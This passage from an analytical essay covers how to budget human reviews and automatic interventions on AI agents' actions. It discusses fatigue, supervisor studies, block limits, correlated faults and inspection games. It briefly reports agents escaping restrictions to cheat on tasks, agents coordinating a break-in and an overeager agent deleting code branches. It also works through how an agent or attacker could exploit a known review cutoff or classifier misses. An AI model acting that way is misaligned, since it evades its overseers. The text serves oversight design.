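Suppose the catch rate falls evenly from 17 to 5 percent over 50 reviews, or 0.24 percentage points per review. The reviewer is fresh and expects to examine 20 more actions today, with an average harm of $1,000 each. One extra review now lowers her catch rate on all 20, which adds 20 × 0.0024 × $1,000 = $48 in expected harm. If the action in front of her has an expected harm of $200, reviewing it averts only 0.17 × $200 = $34. She should skip it, even if the review costs no money and she has plenty of reviews left. The review is worthwhile only if the action's expected harm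 is above about $280.

The fatigue term shrinks toward zero late in the day because few reviews remain for fatigue to affect. But the reviewer's catch rate is lower by then, so an action has to be more harmful for reviewing it to yield the same gain. The term is negative while the reviewer is warming up, so a few easy reviews at the start of a shift may be worthwhile as practice.

Rest restores reviewers' attention. Zhang and colleagues reset fatigue to zero between sessions to represent a night's sleep. If the drift that Yu and colleagues found over months is habituation, sleep won't reverse it, and the company would have to move reviewers to other work for a while.

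Fatigue alone doesn't break scale invariance, because both brackets grow in proportion to the harms as long as the catch rate doesn't depend on them. The catch rate might depend on the harms if people look harder when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, those working on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did.

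## Choosing what an intervention does to the agent's work

In the model of Pokharel and colleagues, an override can't make things worse, because the caseworker sees the gain before deciding. A reviewer who interrupts an agent doesn't see the gain in advance and may disrupt work that was about to succeed. The net gain from an intervention is therefore the harm it averts, minus the damage it does to work that would have succeeded, minus the loss from the delay.

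### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that an agent's run will fail if nobody steps in. Suppose that an intervention rescues a failing run with probability *r*, and that each rescue is worth *B*. It disrupts a run that would have succeeded with probability *d*, and each disruption costs *D*. The delay costs *c* in either case. The average net gain is

prB − (1 − p)dD − c,

which is positive when

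p > (dD + c) / (rB + dD).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A correct prediction of failure only means that *p* is high. Even if failure is certain, the net gain is rB − c, so intervening is a waste if it rarely rescues anything.

If a rescue does as much good as a disruption does harm, and the delay does no harm, the break-even probability of failure is d/(r + d). With a 12 percent chance of a rescue (r) and a 56 percent chance of a disruption (d), the supervisor should step in only if the run is more than 82 percent likely to fail. If a rescue does 100 times as much good as a disruption does harm, the threshold drops to about 4.5 percent. Experiments that count solved tasks resemble the first case, and a company trying to save its customer database is in the second. Preventing a particular harm is also easier than rescuing a task. Blocking a deletion command nearly always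 prevents that deletion, whereas a failing task succeeds only if the agent then does the rest correctly.

### When stepping in lowers the success rate

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small language model as the supervisor, a critic that estimated at each step whether the agent's run would fail. If the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. In tests on recorded runs, the critic gave a failing example a higher risk score than a successful one about 94 percent of the time.

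In one task, the agent, Qwen-3-8B, answered 100 questions that require combining several facts. It got 57.0 percent right without a supervisor, and every rule tested for undoing its actions lowered that score.

| When the software undid the last action | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| When the critic's estimate of failure exceeded 70% | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeded 60% | 51.0% |
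| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| At random, in 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, in 50% of steps | 41.7% |

Allowing only late interventions did about as well as the trained critic. The gaps between neighboring rows mean little, since even three rounds of questions could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Another agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell much further, from 64 percent to about 38 percent.

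All the disruptions came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly almost immediately. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer at once, but the critic intervened and the agent began a search. The critic then intervened again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions that got no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

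The critic was less discriminating in use than its test score suggests. In one round, it intervened three or more times on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent alone had answered 58 correctly. At least 36 of the 78 were therefore questions the agent had answered correctly without help. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even if the critic had intervened only in failing runs, it would have raised the success rates of their three agents by just 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but that option is available only when the first attempt does no lasting harm.

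Intervention did help on simulated household chores, where the agent usually failed. The figures of 12 and 56 percent above come from a pilot on 50 of these tasks, in which the agent's failure rate was 89 percent, above the break-even rate of 82 percent. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. Allowing only late interventions brought no improvement here, because waiting protects runs that are going well but misses chances to rescue failing runs early.

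Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before a company turns on any automatic intervention. It should probably be larger than theirs, because one pass over 50 tasks with a failure rate of 89 percent contains only five or six successes, too few for a good estimate of how often interventions disrupt runs that would have succeeded. A company whose agents nearly always succeed would likewise see too few failures to estimate the rescue rate well.

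### When stepping in helps

Vasudev and colleagues argue that the rates of rescue and disruption depend mainly on the agent. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the supervisor matters a great deal too. Its supervisor, HiSentinel, is also a small language model, but it checks each action before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, hold it back and suggest a correction, or pause the agent to ask a person for something only a person can provide. The researchers trained it on the judgments of a larger model that had seen how recorded runs turned out.

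On 50 coding tasks, the agent solved 15 alone and 22 with HiSentinel. Of HiSentinel's 242 interventions, the researchers judged 109 beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. They also tested SWE-PRM, an older method in which a model comments after every five steps. The break-even probabilities below are calculated from their counts, assuming that a rescue does as much good as a disruption does harm.

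| Supervisor (a model in both cases) | Interventions | Judged beneficial | Failing tasks rescued | Successful tasks disrupted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 23% |
| SWE-PRM | 284 | 3 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 93% |

Both rows use the same agent and tasks. Given that the agent failed 70 percent of the tasks without supervision, supervising it was worthwhile with HiSentinel but not with SWE-PRM.

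These counts are small, and the result is fragile. When HiSentinel reused stored computation between steps, a change meant only to save work, solved tasks dropped from 22 to 18. The researchers also judged each intervention from the record up to that point, without replaying the run, so "beneficial" means only that the advice looked sound.

Twenty-seven harmful interventions caused the agent to lose only one solved task, which suggests that an agent can often recover from bad advice. Two weaker versions of HiSentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors that needed correcting, and the agent solved only 17 and 18 tasks with them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that missing a necessary intervention does more harm than a low-risk false alarm. However, supervision increased the amount of text processed per task by about half.

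### Choosing the moment

A supervisor with one intervention per run has to decide when to use it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested five language models in this role. They used 87 recorded runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online retailer, 62 of which would fail without intervention. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action through or replace it with another.

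The researchers then restored the exact state before the replaced action, made the change and let the same agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate, so a supervisor got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway. They also deducted 5 points for each intervention.

After subtracting that charge, the supervisors raised the average success rate by 18.1 to 29.1 points. They intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, with almost no effect on the outcome. This is a much better record than the critic's, but 71 percent of the runs were going to fail, which favors intervention. If the 5-point charge is the only harm from a false alarm, the results imply that Gemini 3.8 Flash is worth using when more than about 1 percent of runs would otherwise fail. For GPT-6 Luna, which raised the most false alarms,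 the threshold is about 5 percent.

Of the supervisors, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earliest, on average 31 percent of the way through a run, and improved the failing runs least, by 30.6 points. When it had the complete record of the same runs and the information that they had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. In 81 percent of the failing runs, its live intervention made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. An agent can still make the same mistake after reading the right document, and the supervisor then has no intervention left to correct it.

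Waiting as long as possible can also make an intervention less effective. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of each failed run, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Across 13 models that saw complete records, corrections in the first quarter of a run gained 47.1 points, while those in the third quarter gained 26.8. Corrections to the final step gained 90.4 points when the models chose that step themselves, mostly in runs that lacked a single closing action. Each group contains different runs, so these figures don't show what would happen if a supervisor made the same correction at a different step. But they suggest that finding the mistaken action works better than following a fixed rule such as "intervene late".

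People seem to wait longer than language models before stepping in. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), people and models each acted as a teacher who watched a simulated student work through brain teasers and could step in only once.

| Teacher | Stepped in | Average moment | Stepped in when the student would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 74% of the way through | 37% |
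| Language models | 94% | 24% of the way through | 72% |

When the models saw the whole attempt and its result first, they never interrupted a student who would have been right. People still interrupted such students 40 percent of the time, sometimes to offer praise. In a larger test with only models as teachers, 25.5 percent of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one. With full information, the harmful share fell to 1.2 percent. Teo and colleagues studied teaching, where holding back can help a student learn, so people's patience in this study doesn't show that they would time interventions on an agent well.

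People may not agree on when an agent needs help. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three people mark where they would step into one coding run of 56 actions. Given the same instructions, they marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The agent eventually solved the task without help, so it didn't need an intervention at any of the 23 marked actions to succeed, though some interventions might have saved time.

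One run and three people are too few to show how much reviewers disagree in general. Still, a company shouldn't judge a supervisor by whether it picks the same moments as one expert. Replaying runs with and without an intervention measures the intervention's effect directly, if the company can restore the state from before it.

### Five forms of intervention

The cost of a mistaken intervention depends heavily on its form.

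| Form | Cost if the agent was right | Can a person reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Delay | Yes, by letting it resume |
| Ask the user a question | Delay and some of the user's attention | Mostly, unless the agent acts on a wrong answer |
| Block the action and let the agent try another way | Often one more attempt, sometimes the task | Usually, by approving the action later |
| Replace the action | The right action doesn't happen and another one does | Only if the new action is reversible |
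| End the run | All the unfinished work | By starting again, though some work may be half done |

Asking is worthwhile when the agent lacks information. Zhao and colleagues also tested HiSentinel on 100 coding tasks with important details removed. The agent solved 33 percent of them when the supervisor could pause it and request the missing details, up from 23 percent. Replacing an action demands more of the supervisor, who has to know the right action as well as recognize the wrong one. A wrong refund is as hard to recover when the supervisor issues it as when the agent does.

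Ending a run can't rescue it, so the only benefit is the harm and expense avoided. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses simple learned rules, rather than a person or language model, to end coding runs that look likely to fail. It saved 34 percent of the text the agent would have processed. The reported percentages imply that 22 of every 120 runs would have succeeded, and that the monitor ended 3 of these along with 29 that would have failed. This trade is worthwhile if computation is expensive relative to the value of a solved task.

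Blocking an action and letting the agent try another way usually disrupts its work much less. When Claude Code is blocked, it is told why and instructed to find a safer approach without working around the boundary. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to only a single retry. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In both products, the supervisor is a model rather than a person.

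An inexpensive retry can change which actions deserve a person's time. In the earlier example, one action in 20 would do $10,000 of harm, and human review was much better than automatic blocking because each block cost $600. If the agent can usually find another way, so that a block costs only $20 on average, automatic blocking gains $480 per action and review gains $499. With a limited number of reviews, the company should compare the $19 difference with the cutoff, and will nearly always do better to use the review elsewhere.

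### A limit on blocks

Claude Code stops an agent and escalates to the user after its classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, it then falls back to manual approvals. If no user is present, it ends the process.

This limit is a budget, but a person takes over when the classifier reaches it, whereas the default stands when the caseworker runs out of overrides. There is therefore no reason to save the classifier's blocks for more serious actions, and raising the cutoff as the limit approached would only let dangerous actions through. The limit is meant to detect an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

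A higher limit means fewer interruptions but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts. If the classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, an agent that makes repeated dangerous attempts has a 43 percent chance of getting one through before the third block in a row. If a person took over after the first block, the chance would be 17 percent. Misses are probably not independent, because an agent that repeats a command will usually get the same verdict. The calculation fits an agent that tries a different method each time.

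Letting the agent try another way after a block reduces the number of calls to a person. In the running example, the classifier raises about 40 false alarms a day, which would take up most of the 50 reviews if each went to a person. Suppose instead that a person is called only after three blocks in a row, and that each retry after a false alarm has an even chance of being blocked again. A quarter of the 40 false alarms would then lead to a call, so a person would get about 10 calls a day. Each call could still take more than one review, because manual approvals may continue afterwards.

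In a long session, false alarms alone can bring a harmless agent to the limit of twenty blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, this happens after about 5,000 actions. Codex mostly avoids this by counting recent denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation gives its limits as three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, within a single turn of the agent's work. But an agent denied at every tenth review would never reach either limit, whereas a total of twenty would catch it after 200 reviews. A company could use both kinds of limit, with the total set higher for longer sessions.

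## When harmful actions come together, or the agent responds to the rule

The caseworker's rule assumes that one case doesn't help predict the next, and that nobody changes their behavior because of the cutoff. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. If a company runs many copies of one agent, the copies share the same faults. And an agent, or somebody trying to misuse it, might learn which actions the reviewers let through.

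### One fault, a hundred harmful actions

Suppose an update makes the company's agents mistake a shared folder for a temporary one. They make 100 harmful deletions in an hour, one every 36 seconds, and each does $1,000 of damage. The reviewer has all 50 of her reviews left. Each review takes nine minutes, and she recognizes every harmful deletion she examines.

| | She stops deletions one by one | She pauses all similar deletions after the first discovery |
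|---|---|---|
| Other deletions go ahead while she examines one | 7 stopped, $93,000 of damage, 7 reviews used | 86 stopped, $14,000 of damage, 1 review used |
| All deletions wait for approval until the end of the day, then go ahead | 50 stopped, $50,000 of damage, 50 reviews used | 100 stopped, no damage, 1 review used |

Working one by one, she either falls behind the agents or spends the whole day's budget on a single fault.

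A pause also delays harmless deletions. Suppose there are four of these for every harmful one, and each delay costs $20. In the first row, the pause prevents another $85,000 of damage and delays 340 harmless deletions at a cost of $6,800, for a net gain of $78,200. Reviewers should compare this net gain with the cutoff, rather than the $1,000 from blocking one more deletion. Each intervention should therefore address a whole fault rather than a single deletion, and the budget has to cover the number of separate faults in a day.

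After one bad deletion, the reviewer can't be sure there is a shared fault. If there isn't, the pause holds up 425 harmless deletions and costs $8,500. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a shared fault is above 8,500/(78,200 + 8,500), or about 10 percent. She can also end the pause as soon as she finds the first deletion was a one-off.

Deciding which actions count as similar is harder. Software companies face the same problem with crash reports. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes how Windows Error Reporting sorted billions of reports into "buckets", which developers used to decide what to repair first. A Microsoft blog post (2020) explains that buckets that are too coarse mix unrelated failures, while buckets that are too fine can split one problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day into thousands of buckets. Each then holds a single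 report, and none reaches the count that triggers an automatic bug report.

The company would need a pause that is narrower than stopping everything the agents do but broader than blocking deletions of one particular file. The visible action may also not show what caused the problem. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which analyzed 385 faults in agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component. A fault that first causes a bad deletion may later cause a bad payment, which pausing deletions would not prevent.

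### Why different agents fail together

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same language model can fail at the same time on the same inputs. Buying agents from several companies helps less than one might expect.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same missile-defense program using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screen on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The main cause was one geometrical mistake, which agents from different companies made in all three languages. Their programs computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle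 that contains them.

Combining different programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. But a vote can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share.

Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company.

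Agents can also influence one another directly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated OpenAI agents that had coordinated a break-in at another company. They carried out the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, which evaluates AI models.

### Holding reviews back for a burst

More reviews are worth saving when harmful actions come in bursts, even if their average number stays the same. Suppose each morning review would prevent $100 of harm, and serious actions, which each do $1,000 of harm, come only in the afternoon. The reviewer should save one more review if the chance of needing it for a serious action is above 10 percent.

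If serious actions occur independently and average 20 each afternoon, she should hold back 26 reviews. Now suppose that they all come from a fault that occurs one day in five and produces 100 serious actions that afternoon. The average is still 20, but each of her 50 reviews now has a 20 percent chance of being needed, so she should hold back all 50. On the four days in five without the fault, she will give up the morning's gains and not need the reviews she held back.

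If she can pause a whole class of actions, she needs far fewer reviews. Suppose she needs three to find the fault and check how far it extends. She should then hold back three and use the other 47 in the morning. This works only if she is on duty and free when the fault occurs.

A company that knows only the average will probably save too little. Jiang (2023), in *Constant Approximation for Network Revenue Management with Markovian-Correlated Customer Arrivals*, points out that when arrivals are independent, the variance of the number of arrivals can't exceed the average number. With an average of 20, the standard deviation is then at most about 4.5, compared with 40 in the example with one fault every five days.

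### What an early harmful action should do to the cutoff

An early harmful action may be a sign of more to come. Whether it should raise or lower the cutoff depends on what an intervention can stop.

Suppose the reviewer has one intervention left and one more action will follow the current one. If the agents share a fault, the next action will do $2,000 of harm. Otherwise it will do $400. She puts the chance of a shared fault at 10 percent before she sees anything wrong, and at 60 percent after she sees a harmful action.

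| Chance of a shared fault | Cutoff if an intervention stops one action | Cutoff if an intervention stops the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $560 | $360 |
| 60% | $1,360 | $160 |

In the middle column, the cutoff is the average harm of the next action. The discovery makes the saved intervention more valuable, so she should raise the cutoff and even let an action with $1,000 of harm go ahead. In the last column, stopping the fault now also prevents the later $2,000 of harm. She gives up only the chance to stop the $400 action on a day without a fault, and that chance shrinks as a fault becomes more likely. An early harmful action should therefore lower the cutoff when the reviewer can act on the common cause.

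When reviewing an action and overriding it are separate steps, discovering a harmful action also raises the expected harm of similar actions that haven't happened yet, so more of them deserve a review at any given cutoff. The scoring software should be able to raise these estimates within minutes.

Jiang's rule for selling airline seats has a separate cutoff for each combination of time and "system state", which here could be calm or alarmed. If every customer takes one seat, the rule earns on average at least half as much as the best possible rule. In *Revenue Management with Calendar-Aware and Dependent Demands*, Li, Rusmevichientong and Topaloglu (2024) similarly let the chance of accepting a customer depend on how many arrived in the previous period. A company could keep one table of cutoffs for ordinary hours and another for the hours after a discovery.

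An override rule that accounts for how harmful actions are related requires information that reviewers usually won't have. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), a study of security alerts with a limited audit budget, accepts that the best policy would use the correlation between alerts, but calls this impractical and treats each alert separately.

A reviewer with a single intervention each day has a simpler option. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping with Maximum Value Knowledge* (Kleer and Noordenbos, 2025) assumes that the chooser knows only the distribution of the day's largest value. Its rule sets one fixed cutoff, chosen to maximize the cutoff times the chance that the largest value reaches it. Suppose the worst action does $1,000 of harm on nine days in ten and $20,000 on the tenth. A cutoff of $1,000 guarantees that the reviewer averts at least $1,000 of harm a day on average, and a cutoff of $20,000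 guarantees at least $2,000, so the reviewer should use the higher cutoff. The guarantee holds however the harmful actions cluster. Kleer and Noordenbos prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no rule can guarantee much more over a long horizon.

### When the reviewed party knows the rule

If a tax office audits every deduction above $5,000 and none below, it should expect many claims for $4,900. A fixed cutoff works in the caseworker's model because the families' needs don't depend on it. But a party that wants to get something past the reviewer can use a known cutoff to work out what will pass.

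Mathematicians studied this problem for arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), an inspector can examine a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspected party can see whether the inspector has used it, and wants to commit one violation. The inspector gets 1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it and 0 if there is none, and the other party gets the opposite. These are the inspector's payoffs from each pair of choices in the first period:

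| | The other party complies now | The other party violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has already used the inspection, so the other party can safely violate in the second period. The bottom left entry is 0 because the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the other party complies then too.

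If the inspector always inspects in the first period, the other party waits and gets away with a violation in the second. If she always saves the inspection, the other party violates at once. A predictable inspector therefore gets −1 either way. Suppose instead that she inspects in the first period with probability *p*. Her average payoff is −p if the other party complies then, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it violates. The other party will choose whichever is worse for her, so she does best by making the two equal:

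−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3.

The inspector's average payoff is then −1/3 whatever the other party does. The same calculation for the other party shows that it should violate in the first period with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the other party violates successfully with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and does not violate with probability 4/9.

The inspector randomizes because her opponent's behavior depends on what she is likely to do. The caseworker gains nothing from randomizing, because neither the gain from using an override today nor the value of saving it depends on whether others can predict her.

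The inspector doesn't have to keep her probabilities secret. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets her announce them in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that if she can commit to them, the other party complies for as long as she has inspections left. Commitment helps when even a caught violation harms the inspector. If it does her half as much harm as a missed one, announcing the probabilities cuts her average loss in the two-period game from 2/3 to 1/3. A company could publish its review probabilities too, as long as it keeps each draw secret and hides the number of reviews left.

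For longer horizons, the probability of inspecting depends only on the numbers of inspections and periods left, provided the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to the reward for a successful one. Von Stengel finds that if detection ends the game with no further penalty, an inspector with *m* inspections for *n* periods should inspect with probability *m*/*n*. That is the same share as under the k/n rule, but the inspector gives every period an equal chance of inspection instead of picking the worst actions.

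The inspector may also have to act much sooner than a caseworker would. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* gives the example of a factory with 20 truckloads of toxic waste, one for each of 20 days, and an inspector who can check it once. Legal disposal costs half as much as being caught dumping. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect on the first day with a probability of one half, because at any lower probability the factory would do better by dumping.

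### Do agents respond to review in this way?

There is limited evidence that they do. In March 2026, Anthropic listed four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. It said it did not currently see the last of these in practice. The past examples it gave from its internal incident log were all cases of overeagerness, such as an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a code repository.

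Later reports are less reassuring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks. These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes get around limits on purpose, but weaker evidence that an agent would learn a reviewer's cutoff and plan a day's actions around it. METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents, which should help settle the question.

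An attacker who plants instructions for an agent can certainly respond to a known rule, whatever the agent's own motives.

Even so, most recorded harm from coding agents seems to come from mistakes and overreach, and this is the best argument for a ranked rule. An agent that misreads an instruction isn't trying to stay below the cutoff. Choosing reviews at random then takes attention away from the worst actions without deterring anyone. Randomizing may also be unnecessary when the agent and the reviewer want the same outcome. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust or check. If a suitable shared objective links their interests, the game has a stable solution in which neither randomizes.

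The company can combine the two approaches. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) does this for database audits by limiting the budget for each type of alert and randomizing the order in which the auditor examines the types. In the running example, the reviewer could examine the 40 worst actions and choose the other 10 at random.

Choosing some reviews at random sacrifices less of the harm averted when harms are heavy-tailed. If every action does some harm, giving up review of the 41st to 50th worst actions averts about 17 percent less harm when harms are exponential, but only about 7 percent less under a power law with α = 1.5. The random reviews recover a little of this loss.

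Ten random reviews spread over the whole day would give each remaining action a 0.1 percent chance of review. If the company draws the ten from the 200 actions just below the cutoff, each of those has a 5 percent chance. At that chance, the reviews deter a violation only if the other party would lose more than 19 times as much from being caught as it would gain from success. A person who plants instructions might lose that much if the company can trace the attack. Nobody knows what would count as such a loss for an agent, so the company should expect these ten reviews to detect violations more than to deter them.

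## Running the rule for a day and checking that it works

Before the day begins, the company has to divide its 50 reviews among ranked reviews, random reviews and a reserve for bursts. Suppose its agents work from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and take about 1,250 actions an hour.

### The morning plan

1. Take out the actions that a person must always review. They wait in a separate queue with its own staff time.
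2. Divide the 50 reviews into 30 for the highest-ranked actions, 10 for random ones and a reserve of 10.
3. Convert each risk score into an expected gain from review, and use last month's log to find the gain that any given share of actions exceeds.
4. Set the opening cutoff at 30/10,000, so that the top 0.30 percent of actions qualify.
5. Draw ten secret numbers between 1 and 10,000. The reviewer will examine the actions in those positions, whatever their scores.
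6. After each action, divide the ranked reviews left by the number of actions still expected, and look up the new cutoff.

The first step is difficult because software has to recognize the compulsory actions. Yan had a language model sort agents' tools by what they can do, then simulated rules that forbade one kind of action at a time. The model let through 14 percent of the tools that each rule should have stopped and blocked 4 percent that it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the 14 percent only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The company should therefore list its most dangerous tools by hand.

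If the same person also has to do the compulsory reviews, the earlier example leaves only 22 reviews for everything else. Dividing these in the same proportions as before gives about 13 ranked reviews and an opening cutoff at the top 0.13 percent.

Scores can also be too coarse for the third step. If 60 actions a day share the highest score, the software can't tell which 30 rank highest. It should pick half at random, because taking them in order of arrival would use up the ranked reviews by midday.

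### From eight to four

Suppose that expected gains follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1, and that the morning is busy.

| Time | Actions to come | Ranked reviews left | Share that qualifies | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | $48 |
| 10:00 | 7,500 | 21 | 0.28% | $50 |
| Noon | 5,000 | 10 | 0.20% | $63 |
| 2:30, before the reserve's release | 1,875 | 4 | 0.21% | $60 |
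| 2:30, after the release | 1,875 | 14 | 0.75% | $26 |
| 3:30 | 625 | 5 | 0.80% | $25 |

By noon the reviewer has used 20 ranked reviews instead of the expected 15, so only the top 0.2 percent of actions now qualify. An action with an expected gain of $55 would have qualified for review at ten o'clock but no longer does. If the agents are also working faster than usual and 6,000 actions are still to come, the qualifying share falls to 0.17 percent.

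A morning like this is no cause for alarm. If the percentiles from last month's log are accurate, each ranked review is equally likely to fall before or after noon, so the number of reviews used by noon behaves like the number of heads in 30 coin tosses. It will be 20 or more on about one day in 20. It will be from 10 to 20 on about 96 percent of days, so a company whose count is often outside that range should check its percentiles.

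The reserve is for tracing a fault that could produce many harmful actions. The reviewer uses it as soon as she finds a harmful action that probably shares a cause with others. If she finds none, she should release the reserve by 2:30, because its ten reviews take 90 minutes and there won't be time for all of them after that.

Even then, she can't do them alone. At 2:30 she has four ranked reviews and about two random ones left. Adding ten makes about 16, which is about 144 minutes of work, and she has only 90 minutes. So the reserve has to be a colleague's time. The colleague does other work until a fault appears or until 2:30, whichever comes first.

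In this example, on a day without a fault, holding ten reviews until 2:30 reduces the harm the reviewer averts by about 2 percent, compared with ranking all 40 non-random reviews from the start. Never releasing the ten would reduce it by about 9 percent.

### What the random reviews can prove

A log of ranked reviews contains only actions the software scored highly. If the software underrates some kind of harm, such as slow leaks of customer data, reviewers will rarely see it. That harm will then look rare in the log, and nobody will have a reason to correct the score. An estimate of α from the log would describe the harms the software detects, which may have a different tail from the ones it misses.

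Random reviews give every action a known chance of being examined, so their results apply to the whole day's work. But ten reviews a day provide weak evidence. Suppose that 300 random reviews, or six working weeks' worth, find nothing dangerous. If a share *q* of actions were dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^300, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 1 percent. The company can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 percent, or 100 dangerous actions a day. Lowering that limit to one dangerous action a day would take about 30,000 clean reviews, or 12 years.

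The figure of 100 holds only if reviewers recognize every dangerous action they examine. If they catch 17 percent of them, 300 clean reviews would be compatible with about 590 dangerous actions a day. The company should therefore assign the random reviews to its most careful people and allow more than nine minutes for each review if necessary.

The company can learn more by sampling some groups of actions more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. For example, it might take five of the ten random reviews from the 200 actions just below the cutoff and five from the other 9,770. Each action in the first group then has a 1 in 40 chance of review, so each dangerous one the reviewer finds stands for about 40. In the second group, each stands for about 1,950. A single discovery there would change the estimate greatly, so one month's figure is weak evidence.

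Software can check far more actions than people can. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), an automated audit reconstructs the circumstances of each action an agent took and replays suspicious ones in an isolated environment to confirm that they would break a policy. The audit cost an estimated $0.0028 per action, so checking a day's 10,000 actions would cost $28, compared with $450 for 50 human reviews at $9 each. It typically took 0.43 seconds per action, but one action in 20 took at least 1.9 seconds. *LatentRiskBench* therefore suggests auditing actions with outside effects before they go ahead, and auditing less risky internal ones later or by sampling. Its own audit ran on records of finished work and didn't block a live agent. The company would still need people to examine some of the actions the audit passed, since it can miss violations.

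### Planted tests

Random reviews can't measure how often reviewers miss a danger, because the company usually doesn't know whether an approved action was safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends putting known failures into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The failures can be synthetic or copies of past near misses. Approving a planted action must have no effect, and the software should tell the reviewer that it was a test as soon as she decides. Otherwise she might pause a whole class of harmless actions.

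Suppose the company plants two tests a day and reviewers catch 24 of the 40 they see in a month. Their catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 45 to 75 percent, which is precise enough to tell decent reviewers from very poor ones.

Detecting fatigue takes longer. If the catch rate really fell from 17 percent in the first half of a shift to 5 percent in the second, the company would need about 100 tests in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. At two tests a day, this would take about five months.

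Two tests use up 4 percent of the day's reviews. They also make dangerous actions more common in the queue, and reviewers may look harder when there is more to find. The measured catch rate could then be higher than the true rate, especially if real dangerous actions come up only once a month.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Reviewers who discover secret tests may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. They may also start to treat every strange action as a probable test, which could make them careless about what happens after they block it. The company should tell them in advance that tests exist, and it should use the results to set workloads, not to discipline individuals. It can also run fewer tests by using real cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests taking past decisions, working out the right answers without time pressure, and comparing them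 with what reviewers decided under their normal load. This adds nothing to the queue, but it works only if the past cases include enough dangerous actions.

### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Likely causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
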